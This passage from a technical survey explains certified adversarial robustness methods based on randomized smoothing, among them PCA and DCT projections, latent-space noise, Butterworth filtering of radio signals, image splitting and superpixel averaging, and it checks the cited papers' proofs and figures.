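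A few components can describe most images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If two such pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their shared brightness, the direction (1, 1)/√2, has a variance of 1.95, and their difference, the direction (1, −1)/√2, has a variance of 0.05. Keeping only the shared brightness preserves 97.5% of the total variance. Across a whole photograph, broad patches of light and dark account for most of the variance and fine detail for very little. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports that 620 components hold 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each.

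Training images hardly vary in the directions that PCA discards, so training does little to keep a network's decision boundary away from the data in those directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites experiments by Shamir and colleagues in which the boundaries of ordinary networks followed a low-dimensional surface around the data, leaving the networks open to imperceptible changes. But PCA ignores the labels, so the low-variance directions it discards may contain a faint pattern that separates two classes.

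Projection alone does not prove that a classifier is robust. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a 2018 defence that kept only the strongest frequencies in each image and was later broken by an attack designed for it.

### More noise in fewer directions

Awasthi and colleagues use projection so that they can add more noise. An image with n numbers of typical size 1 has an ℓ2 length of √n, and noise of level σ has a length of about σ√n. Projecting onto r well-chosen dimensions barely changes the image but shortens the noise to about σ√r. The noise level could then rise by a factor of √(n/r) with about the same ratio of noise length to image length as without projection.

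Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Find the top 200 principal components of each colour channel, which has 1,024 numbers in a CIFAR image.
2. Put the projection in front of the network and multiply the usual noise level by λ√(n/r), where λ is a setting to tune.
3. Train the network on attacked images, using attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier.
4. Certify each image with the ordinary smoothing formula.

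With n = 1,024 and r = 200, √(n/r) is 2.26. The best results came from λ = 0.5, so the noise level rose by a factor of only 1.13.

The argument from lengths suggests a larger benefit because it compares the total noise with the total image. The noise still has standard deviation σ in each direction that the projection keeps, and raising σ obscures the weaker components. A linear classifier whose weights lie in the subspace gains nothing, because the discarded noise never affected its output. A deep network can gain, since it no longer has to learn to ignore 824 noisy directions per channel.

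Awasthi and colleagues compared their networks with those of Salman and colleagues, who used the same kind of training without a projection. When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images had to be certified at a radius of 1.0, clean accuracy was about 50% without the projection and about 65% with it. At very small radii, the networks without the projection did better, because the projection loses some detail.

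These accuracies come from the curves of networks trained with different settings, and part of the gap may be due to the ceiling on certified radii. The unprojected networks used noise levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, so only the much noisier network with σ = 0.5 can certify anything at a radius of 1.0. Raising σ by 13%, from 0.25 to 0.28, lifts the ceiling to 1.08. The comparison did not include an unprojected network trained at σ = 0.28, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the projection.

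### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

Projection can also help against an attacker limited in the ℓ∞ norm. The usual way to convert an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius is to divide it by √d, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this conversion with state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

When a projection Π comes before the network, only the projected part of a change matters. The defender can therefore divide by the ∞→2 operator norm of Π:

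‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest ‖Πz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1.

This norm lies between √r and √d, and it is small when each kept direction involves few coordinates. In four dimensions, for example, projecting onto (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a norm of 1. Projecting onto (½, ½, ½, ½) gives 2, the same as with no projection, because an attacker who raises all four coordinates by 1 moves entirely within the subspace.

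Pixel coordinates work poorly for this projection because the leading component of a set of photographs is usually close to overall brightness, which changes every pixel at once. Awasthi and colleagues therefore use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. In the DCT, brightness is a single coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit then restricts how much the attacker can change each wave, instead of each pixel. To justify this threat model, they show that a large change to one wave can be visible even if no pixel changes by more than 0.09.

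Computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the certificate. Awasthi and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound. They give each coordinate a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to d, and find the smallest μ for which zᵀΠz ≤ μ Σαᵢzᵢ² for every z. If no coordinate of z exceeds 1 in size, then

‖Πz‖₂² = zᵀΠz ≤ μ Σαᵢzᵢ² ≤ μd.

So √(μd) is a valid bound for any choice of weights. Equal weights give √d, and the algorithm adjusts them step by step to lower the bound. The best bound this method can reach is at most about 1.25 times the true norm.

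They searched for directions that involve few DCT coordinates but still reproduce the images well. With 200 dimensions per channel, the bound was 30.22 on CIFAR-10 and 29.97 on CIFAR-100. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0165 in DCT coordinates, compared with 0.0090 under the ordinary conversion. This 83% gain comes from the changes that the projection removes, so it requires no more votes for the winning class. It does not hold against an attacker whose limit applies to pixels.

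### Adding the noise inside the network

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, split a network into an encoder and a classifier and add noise to the encoder's output instead of the image, mainly to save computation. The encoder runs once per image, and only the classifier runs on every noisy copy. The R/L rule then converts the certified radius for the encoder's output into one for the original image.

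A loose bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant L would waste most of the radius, so Zeng and colleagues build the encoder from parts that cannot stretch distances:

- Orthogonal convolutions preserve the distance between any two inputs.
- GroupSort, which takes the place of the usual activation function, sorts the values within small groups.
- Shortcut connections, which normally add a layer's input to its output, take a weighted average of the two instead.

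The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, and the radius carries over unchanged. Zeng and colleagues say the encoder preserves distances exactly, which is too strong, since GroupSort maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2). Their proof requires only that the encoder not increase distances.

The encoder does not have to reduce the number of dimensions either. On CIFAR-10, its output had at least 32,768 numbers, more than ten times as many as the image. The method needed less computation because it ran fewer layers on each noisy copy.

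| Dataset and noise level | Clean accuracy, ordinary / latent | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 80.8% / 77.6% | 0.472 / 0.444 | 11.2 / 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 49.4% / 50.7% | 0.532 / 0.524 | 13.0 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 73.9% / 69.7% | 0.654 / 0.532 | 99.8 / 47.9 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 69.2% / 65.1% | 2.123 / 1.854 | 87.9 / 46.9 |

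On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, certification took about half the time, but the average radius fell by 18.7%. Zeng and colleagues give the loss as 14.07%, which does not match their figures. The ImageNet accuracies look too high. Ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.0 reached only 56.0% in the much later comparison by Sun and colleagues, so these noise levels may refer to a different pixel scale. A different scale would not affect the comparison between the two systems.

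Adding the noise deeper in the network saves more time but lowers accuracy further. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, making 13/18 of the network orthogonal instead of 9/18 cut the time to 6.1 seconds, but clean accuracy fell to 71.3% and the average radius to 0.387. Zeng and colleagues suggest that orthogonal layers are harder to train and can represent fewer functions. The number of noisy copies stays the same, and *LipNeXt* (2026) still lists the thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image as a fundamental limitation of smoothing.

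### Certifying the discarded directions

Pfrommer and colleagues keep the whole certified set, whereas the R/L rule keeps only a ball from it. The columns of their matrix U are the first p principal components, so Uᵀx describes the image x as a list of p numbers. The system adds noise to this list, multiplies each noisy list by U to turn it back into an image, and classifies the result.

The system receives x + δ only through

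Uᵀ(x + δ) = Uᵀx + Uᵀδ.

If the smoothed classifier is constant within distance R of Uᵀx, the prediction is the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

Any alteration δ is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and Uᵀδ depends only on the part inside. The certificate therefore still holds if the attacker changes the image by up to R within the subspace and by any amount perpendicular to it. If the image had three coordinates and the projection kept two, the certified region would be an infinitely long cylinder of radius R. The proof works for any set of perpendicular directions, but principal components preserve images much better than random directions do. On CIFAR-10, 450 principal components generally gave better certificates than 1,500 random directions.

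The certified ℓ2 radius is still R, because the cylinder ends at distance R in every kept direction. A larger R would require more noise or a higher share of votes. In the experiments, the radii were about the same as those of ordinary smoothing.

### Why they compare volumes

A radius doesn't measure the protection in the discarded directions, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare the volumes of certified regions. They mainly argue that volume is the natural single number for a region that extends farther in some directions than in others, and earlier work on such regions used it too. They also note that the volume of an ordinary certified ball shrinks extremely fast as the number of dimensions grows. In their method, this shrinkage depends on the p kept dimensions instead of all d.

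An infinite cylinder has infinite volume, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid images. Each pixel value has a range of 1, which gives the whole cube a volume of 1. Calculating the exact volume is hard, but they prove that it is at least

Vₚ Rᵖ (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p), for R ≤ ½ − t.

Here Vₚ is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius 1. The number t is the largest pixel difference that remains after the attacker brings x as close as possible to a uniform mid-grey image by changing it only in the discarded directions. Computing t takes about 16 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. The formula multiplies the volume of a ball in the kept directions by a lower bound on the volume of a slice of the cube in the discarded directions.

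They kept 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives clean accuracy and the median volume for correctly classified images. The last column gives the radius of an ℓ2 ball with that volume.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Median certified volume | Radius of an equal ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.2 |
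| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 0.7 |
| SVHN | Projected | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ | 4.1 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ | 0.5 |
| SVHN | ANCER | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ | 0.7 |

ANCER adjusts the noise for each image and each direction. Its certificates are invalid in the form tested here, for the reasons Súkeník and colleagues gave. Pfrommer and colleagues include it as an optimistic upper bound on what such methods could achieve.

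### What the volumes measure

A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 is a factor of about 2.5 per dimension when spread evenly over the images' 3,072 dimensions. On SVHN the factor is about 7.6.

The reported volumes also barely reflect robustness in the kept directions. In the formula, a larger R makes the ball bigger but the slice smaller, and the product is greatest at R = p(1 − 2t)/(2d). Pfrommer and colleagues substitute this value whenever the certified radius is larger. For CIFAR-10 with 450 components, the substitute can never exceed 0.073, and with t = 0.4, which they give as typical, it is 0.015. Every image with a certified radius above 0.015, whether 0.02 or 1.0, then gets a volume of about 10⁻³¹⁶⁰, close to the reported median.

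This is a weakness of the lower bound, since the true volume depends on R. The true volume is also larger than the reported one, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of projection on this measure. But even an exact volume would be a poor guide to security, because an attacker chooses an alteration instead of drawing one at random, and a region that fills a large share of the cube can still have a boundary close to the original input.

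Comparing balls in different norms shows the same difficulty. Pfrommer and colleagues also tested an ℓ1 certificate on CIFAR-10, and its median volume was 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³, which corresponds to an ℓ1 radius of about 0.43. An ℓ1 ball of that radius allows a single pixel value to change by almost as much as an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 does, but its volume is smaller by more than 5,000 orders of magnitude. The certified volume can also be large because the projection discards too much. If no components are left, the classifier returns the same class for every image and the certified volume is 1, the largest possible.

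Clean accuracy would reveal that extreme case, and Pfrommer and colleagues report it alongside the volume. The certified radius should also be reported. A defender doesn't need the volume to check whether the certificate covers a particular alteration δ, since testing whether ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R takes a single matrix multiplication.

### Attacks outside the subspace

Unlimited protection in the discarded directions is useful only if attackers can exploit those directions. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this with an attack that may change an image only in low-variance directions. They excluded the components that hold 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, then attacked a network that used neither smoothing nor projection. The attack succeeded far more often than random changes of the same size, and people could still easily recognise the altered images at an ℓ∞ limit of 32/255.

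However, the restricted attack needed an ℓ∞ limit about four times as large as an ordinary attack's to succeed as often. On CIFAR-10, losing 620 of the 3,072 dimensions made the attack much harder, even though the attacker could still use the other 2,452. This suggests that much of the network's weakness to small changes involves the directions that a projection keeps. The factor of four may be too high, because the restricted attack took only 5 steps and the ordinary one took 40.

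Another test on CIFAR-10 compared smoothed classifiers with and without the projection. The attacker had one limit on the change to any pixel and another on the ℓ2 size of the change in the directions the projection keeps. Each cell gives the accuracy without the projection, then with it.

| Limit in the kept directions | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% / 79% | 71% / 79% | 59% / 79% |
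| 0.25 | 65% / 69% | 60% / 69% | 50% / 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% / 58% | 50% / 58% | 39% / 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% / 35% | 28% / 35% | 20% / 35% |

With the projection, accuracy does not depend on how much the attacker changes the input in the discarded directions, as the proof requires. But the advantage is large only when those changes are large. At 8/255, a common limit in CIFAR-10 tests, the advantage is between 1 and 4 percentage points. A change of size 1.0 in the kept directions lowers the projected system's accuracy from 79% to 35%.

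Large changes in the discarded directions may also alter the true class, which would make the certificate an example of excessive invariance. Suppose an attacker draws a 7 over a photographed 3 in a fine checkerboard of light and dark pixels. The average brightness of each small patch hardly changes, so most of the drawing lies in the discarded directions, and the attacker can remove the rest. With enough contrast, people would probably read a 7, but the system would provably still answer 3. The images at 32/255 are not enough to tell whether large changes alter the true class, because the certificate allows changes up to the full range of the pixels.

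A defender could avoid this by claiming less than the theorem proves. The claim could cover changes of up to R in the kept directions and up to some larger limit in the discarded ones. People would check that inputs changed by that larger limit still have the same labels.

### Discarding noisy copies instead of projecting them

A defender who knows roughly where real images lie could also discard noisy copies that land far from them and count only the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this filtering can invalidate the usual certificate. The share of copies that survive the filter depends on the input, so an attacker can change it. This problem doesn't arise with a projection, which applies the same rule to every noisy copy and always returns a vote.

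In their one-dimensional example, σ = 1 and the filter discards every copy between −1 and 1. The classifier assigns copies below −1 to class 0 and copies above 1 to class 1. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving copies fall in class 0. The ordinary formula would give a radius of 0.19 for this share, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. Class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula with both probabilities gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the shares among surviving copies are safe to use if the region the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. All points within a fixed distance of a flat subspace form a convex region, so a filter based on principal components would be safe, but one that follows a curved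 surface through the data generally would not.

### Certifying a simple classifier on top of an encoder

A pretrained network can represent images in a way that separates the classes much better than a principal subspace, which is flat. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use such a network as an encoder and add no noise. They assume that the encoder's outputs for each class form roughly a Gaussian cloud, and estimate each cloud's centre, shape and share of the data. They assign an input to the class whose cloud fits it best, then use a formula to calculate a certified radius from how far that class leads the runner-up.

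For example, suppose the encoder returns a single number and two equally common classes have centres at 0 and 4, each with variance 1. An input at 1 has squared distances of 1 and 9 from the centres, which gives a lead of 8. When the class distributions have the same shape, the radius is the lead divided by the rate at which it changes with the input. The lead falls by 8 for each unit the input moves towards 4, so the radius is 8/8 = 1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at 2.

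Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that certified accuracy falls only gradually as the real distribution departs from this model. They report results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that match or exceed the best earlier ones with little computation. The method certifies an image without sampling. However, the certified radius applies to the encoder's output. As with the orthogonal encoder, converting it to a radius for the image requires a proven limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances, and a general pretrained network is not designed to have one.

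## Filtering, down-sampling and splitting the input

A low-pass filter weakens rapid variation, such as fine texture in a photograph or fast waves in a radio signal, and keeps slow variation, such as a photograph's broad areas of light and dark. Like projection onto principal components, it is a fixed linear map, but its designer chooses what to weaken without using training data.

### A filter for radio signals

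Zhang and colleagues built their filtered version of smoothing for modulation classification, the task of identifying how a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. An attacker can broadcast a weak extra signal that makes the classifier misidentify the modulation scheme. The test data, RadioML 2016.10a, contain 220,000 recordings, each 128 pairs of numbers long, covering 11 schemes.

They use a Butterworth filter, which treats all the slow waves almost equally. It multiplies a wave of frequency ω by a gain G, where

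G² = G₀² / (1 + (ω/ω_c)^(2m)).

Here G₀ is the gain at frequency zero, ω_c is the cut-off frequency and m sets how sharply the gain falls beyond it. Zhang and colleagues use m = 2 because a larger m shifts the signal more in time. With G₀ = 1, a wave at half the cut-off frequency keeps 94% of its energy, one at the cut-off keeps 50%, and one at twice the cut-off keeps 6%.

In one study, the energy of clean signals was mostly below frequency 15, on a scale where a cut-off of 64 lets everything through. Attack signals from two standard gradient methods, the single-step FGSM and the multi-step PGD, were spread much more widely. A low cut-off therefore removes a larger share of the attack than of the signal, but one that is too low leaves the classifier too little signal to work with. Accuracy under attack was best at a cut-off of about 20, and higher when the classifier had also trained on filtered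 signals.

Together, the filter and added noise raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.4% for FGSM and 18.2% for PGD. This evidence is empirical and depends on attacks continuing to spread their energy across frequencies. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole alteration into low frequencies, which pass through almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe no attack that adapts to the filter like this.

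The certificate has to allow for such an attacker. With G₀ = 1, the filter amplifies no frequency and leaves the lowest ones unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified ℓ2 radius is R in either order. The filter can enlarge the radius only by raising the share of votes for the winning class.

### A signal type that the filter damages

Zhang and colleagues measured how much energy the filter leaves in each type of signal and in the attacks on it. They give the results in decibels, where −3 dB means about half the energy remains and −10 dB means a tenth remains.

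| Signal type | Clean signal after filtering | Attack after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AM-DSB | −0.20 dB (95%) | −1.28 dB (74%) |
| GFSK | −0.29 dB (94%) | −2.13 dB (61%) |
| BPSK | −1.75 dB (67%) | −3.83 dB (41%) |
| PAM4 | −1.65 dB (68%) | −1.77 dB (67%) |
| AM-SSB | −9.79 dB (10%) | −2.99 dB (50%) |
| Average of all 11 types | −1.94 dB (64%) | −2.47 dB (57%) |

The filter helps a little for most modulation types. It makes almost no difference for PAM4, because it removes nearly the same share of the signal and the attack. For AM-SSB, a form of amplitude modulation that transmits only one side of the signal's spectrum, the filter removes nine-tenths of the signal but only half of the attack, which makes the attack almost five times as strong relative to the signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the filter is symmetric, which suits signals with energy on both sides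 of the spectrum.

A classifier trained on filtered signals may still recognise AM-SSB from the remaining tenth, or from the weakness of the signal. But the filter leaves AM-SSB with a much smaller margin against noise, because it passes slow noise at full strength while removing most of the signal. An average over all 11 types could hide a large loss of accuracy on AM-SSB, so a defender should check each class separately.

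### Certified accuracy on radio signals

The evidence for the filter is weaker in certified defence than in tests under attack. Zhang and colleagues certified the version that filters after the noise is added, using 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. They published certified and clean accuracy as curves, without numerical values, and they describe the curves inconsistently. They write in the abstract that the filtered system significantly outperforms both adversarial training and plain smoothing, but in the results section they report that it beats adversarial training while plain smoothing "consistently outperforms other models".

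The noise level is also unclear. They chose σ = 0.001 as the best setting but also call this number the variance. If it is the standard deviation, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.0032, which is below the smallest attack budget they tested, 0.005. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the limit is about 0.10.

Filtering could still plausibly bring a modest gain because, by the Butterworth formula, a filter with a cut-off of 20 out of 64 passes only about a third of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies. As with a projection, though, a network trained on noisy signals may learn to ignore the high-frequency noise without the filter.

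### Blur and vignette for rotated images

Filtering an image before adding noise is more useful when the attacker cannot choose which frequencies to alter, as in the rotation defence of Fischer and colleagues, where the attacker chooses only an angle. The inner classifier in that defence needs pixel noise to be robust to the interpolation error, which is the difference between rotating an image in two steps and rotating it in one.

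Most of this error lies in fine detail, mainly along edges. Interpolation replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which softens sharp edges but changes smooth areas little. Rotating twice softens the edges twice.

Fischer and colleagues therefore blur each rotated image before they add pixel noise. On ImageNet, they replace every pixel with a weighted average over a 5×5 square, using weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. This reduces the contrast of alternating one-pixel stripes to 11% of its original value and leaves broad areas almost unchanged.

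They also apply a vignette, a mask that blacks out the edges of the image. Rotating a square photograph moves its corners out of the frame, and rotating it back leaves those corners black. This would add a large error that no blur could remove, so a circular mask hides the corners. For shifts, the mask is rectangular.

Neither step weakens the proof if the system applies it consistently. The blur and vignette come after the random rotation, so they are part of the base classifier for the vote over angles. They come before the pixel noise, but the defender measures the interpolation error on the blurred and masked images, which the inner classifier receives. A smaller error needs a smaller certified radius, and so less noise. The radio filter does not reduce the noise needed, because an attacker can move the whole alteration into the frequencies that pass.

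Fischer and colleagues say that the blur does not strongly affect accuracy but greatly reduces the estimated error. On ImageNet, however, the blur lowered the base network's accuracy before any smoothing from 38% to 32%. They report the higher figure as the base accuracy, although the certified system uses the blur. The vignette made no difference on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it raised one network's accuracy from 34% to 56% and lowered another's from 75% to 70%. Both networks were trained on vignetted images, so training alone does not explain the difference.

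### Splitting an image in two

Filters discard part of the input, but *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps every pixel and divides the pixels between two smaller images. This method is unrelated to the one of the same name by Sun and colleagues, which uses a second classifier to choose the noise level.

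The system divides the image into 2×2 blocks and forms two sub-images, one from the two pixels on one diagonal of each block and the other from the remaining two. It adds Gaussian noise of level σ to each sub-image, interpolates it to the original size and passes it to a network trained for that half. It then adds the two vote shares for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

Let pˡ and pʳ be the probabilities that the left and right networks return class A. The certified radius is

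R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(pˡ) + Φ⁻¹(pʳ)).

A short proof follows from the Lipschitz view of smoothing.

1. An alteration δ consists of a part δˡ in one half and a part δʳ in the other. The probability of A falls at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pˡ) − ‖δˡ‖₂/σ) in the left half and to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pʳ) − ‖δʳ‖₂/σ) in the right.
2. The votes of all classes add up to 2 over the two halves. If A keeps a total above 1, no other class can overtake it.
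3. Since 1 − Φ(b) = Φ(−b), the sum Φ(a) + Φ(b) is above 1 exactly when a + b is above zero. Class A therefore wins as long as ‖δˡ‖₂ + ‖δʳ‖₂ < σ(Φ⁻¹(pˡ) + Φ⁻¹(pʳ)).
4. The halves share no pixels, so ‖δ‖₂² = ‖δˡ‖₂² + ‖δʳ‖₂². For a fixed total size, the attacker makes ‖δˡ‖₂ + ‖δʳ‖₂ largest by dividing the change equally, and the sum is then √2‖δ‖₂. Substituting this into step 3 gives R.

For example, with σ = 0.5, pˡ = 0.9 and pʳ = 0.99, the radius is 0.354 × (1.28 + 2.33) = 1.28. Xia and colleagues give a longer derivation of the formula that also covers the case where the runner-up's probability is known. They also show that no larger radius can be certified from pˡ and pʳ alone.

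The order of splitting and adding noise does not matter, because each pixel and its noise go to the same half either way. Together the halves contain all the information in the image, but adding the networks' votes cannot use information that depends on comparing the halves. In an extreme case, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels splits into an all-white half and an all-black half, and neither network can detect the pattern.

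The proof does not extend directly to three or more pieces, because step 3 works only for two. Suppose class A has a probability of 0.9998 in each of three pieces, so that Φ⁻¹ is about 3.5. An attacker who divides the change equally among them needs a total change of size 6.06σ to bring class A down to half the votes. Changing only two pieces takes 5.90σ, so a formula that assumed an equal division would certify too large a change. Xia and colleagues note that the attacker's problem is no longer convex with three or more pieces, and they do not offer a general solution.

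### A test on a linear classifier

If each half is as easy to recognise under noise as the whole image, then pˡ = pʳ = pA, and the formula gives √2 times the ordinary radius. Xia and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because neighbouring pixels are so similar that each half contains most of the image's content.

The following calculation for a linear classifier, which is not in the paper, shows what this assumption leaves out. Let the score be w·x + b, and let m be its value at an input of class +1. The distance to the boundary is m/‖w‖₂, and plain smoothing certifies exactly this distance at any noise level.

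Now divide the pixels so that each half contains weights of length ‖w‖₂/√2, and suppose that each half contributes m/2 to the score. The noise changes each half's score with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂/√2, so

Φ⁻¹(pˡ) = Φ⁻¹(pʳ) = (m/2) / (σ‖w‖₂/√2) = m/(√2σ‖w‖₂).

Putting this into the formula gives

R = (σ/√2) × 2 × m/(√2σ‖w‖₂) = m/‖w‖₂.

The certified radius is the same as with plain smoothing. Each half has half the evidence, but the noise in its score falls only by a factor of √2, so the probabilities are lower, which cancels the √2 in the formula. For example, with m/‖w‖₂ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the predicted class gets 97.7% of the votes on the whole image and 92.1% on each half, and both methods certify a radius of 1.

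This holds even when pixels are redundant. Two neighbouring pixels may have the same colour, but their noise is independent, so a classifier given both can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of √2 compared with a classifier given only one.

Any gain must therefore come from elsewhere, and there are two likely sources. One is a higher limit on the radius that sampling can certify. With 100,000 copies, plain smoothing can certify at most 3.81σ, while unanimous votes in both halves certify √2 × 3.81σ, or about 5.4σ. The higher limit helps inputs far from the decision boundary, even for a linear classifier. It takes twice as many network runs, but doubling the runs for plain smoothing would raise its limit only to 3.98σ.

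The other possible source is that real networks fail to average away the noise when they see the whole image. A half-size image would then lose less than the linear calculation suggests. Whether this happens depends on the network and its training, so only experiments can show it.

### Results of splitting

The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise. Each figure is the better result from the two noise levels listed.

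| Dataset and method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.25, 0.50 | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, split | 0.18, 0.36 | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, split | 0.25, 0.50 | 78.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, plain | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet, split | 0.18, 0.36 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
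| ImageNet, split | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 21.0% |

The zeros are due to the sampling limit, which at σ = 0.5 caps the certified radius at 1.91 for plain smoothing and 2.69 for the split version. Plain smoothing could certify a radius of 2 with more noise, so the 21.0% on ImageNet is not a gain over the best plain smoothing can do.

The gain of 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 suggests that these networks respond to noise in the way that favours splitting. The limit cannot explain the gain, since both methods can certify radii far larger than 0.5. Xia and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks at many noise levels between 0.07 and 0.7, and the split system had a better combination of clean accuracy and average radius. This is stronger evidence than the rise in clean accuracy from 76.2% to 83.4%, which comes from comparing different noise levels.

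Part of the gain may come from having two networks, since combining networks reduces the variation in their predictions. When Xia and colleagues used a two-network ensemble with the split method on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.2% to 54.6%. They did not compare the split method with plain smoothing that used two networks and the same total number of runs.

On ImageNet the split system's advantage is small and varies with the radius. The test used 500 photographs, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Consistency training penalises a network for changing its prediction between noisy copies of an image. With this training and the lower noise levels, the split system scored 58.4% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 54.0% for plain smoothing. With the same noise levels as plain smoothing, it scored 44.6%.

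The confidence level is also slightly wrong. The procedure calculates a lower bound for each half, and each bound can fail with probability α. The certificate as a whole can therefore fail with probability 2α, or 0.002 in these experiments. Using α/2 for each bound would fix this and barely reduce the radius.

Xia and colleagues motivate the method with a known upper bound on the certified radius that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. Their bound shrinks as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of pixel values in the two parts of the image. If the parts are equal, this is 2√2/√d, so splitting changes the constant but not the rate.

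### When the halves meet before classification

The largest reported gains came from adding a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose by 10.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet. But the system recombines the two noisy halves before removing the noise, because the diffusion model works better on a whole image.

This invalidates the first step of the proof. After denoising, the input to each network depends on both halves, so a change in the right half can also affect the left network's vote. A certificate has to cover every alteration within the radius, including one aimed at the diffusion model. Xia and colleagues argue only that an alteration aimed at the classifier has little influence on the diffusion model, which may be true of ordinary attacks.

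A valid radius for this system is easy to find. Each network's probability can now fall by the amount that the whole alteration allows, so both terms in step 1 use ‖δ‖₂. Class A then keeps its majority as long as

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pˡ) + Φ⁻¹(pʳ)),

which is the claimed radius divided by √2. On CIFAR-10, the best result at a claimed radius of 0.75 was 56.7%, and it really applies at 0.53. Plain smoothing with the same diffusion model certified 57.8% at 0.50, so the advantage disappears. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 49.0% at 0.53 and 46.2% at 0.50, which leaves a small advantage.

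### Averaging groups of similar pixels

Average pooling uses the same blocks for every image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) instead divides each image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and gives every pixel the mean value of its group. If a group follows the outline of an object, averaging removes noise without blurring the edge.

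Averaging s pixels in a group chosen in advance reduces the noise level from σ to σ/√s. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and about 50 pixels in each group, the noise level falls to about 0.07. The reduction will be smaller if the program chooses the groups from the noisy image, because it then tends to group pixels with similar noise.

Goli and Farnia choose the groups from the noisy image, so the averaging comes after the noise and the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) holds for any grouping method. However, the program must find new groups for every noisy copy.

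Goli and Farnia nevertheless give a separate theorem for groups that depend on the image. It requires the averaging matrices of any two images to differ by at most ρ times the distance between the images, and it multiplies the radius by 1 − ρ, although their appendix derives a factor of 1/(1 + 3ρ). The condition also rules out superpixels. There are only finitely many ways to group the pixels, so the matrix can change only in jumps, and any jump would break the limit. The certificates still hold because the ordinary theorem covers them, and the experiments use its formula.

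For a fixed grouping, averaging is an orthogonal projection, so its certificate has unlimited directions like the one for principal components.

They tested three superpixel programs and compared each with plain smoothing.

| Dataset | Plain smoothing | With superpixels, range over three programs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.6% | 94.9%–98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.1% | 51.9%–55.0% |
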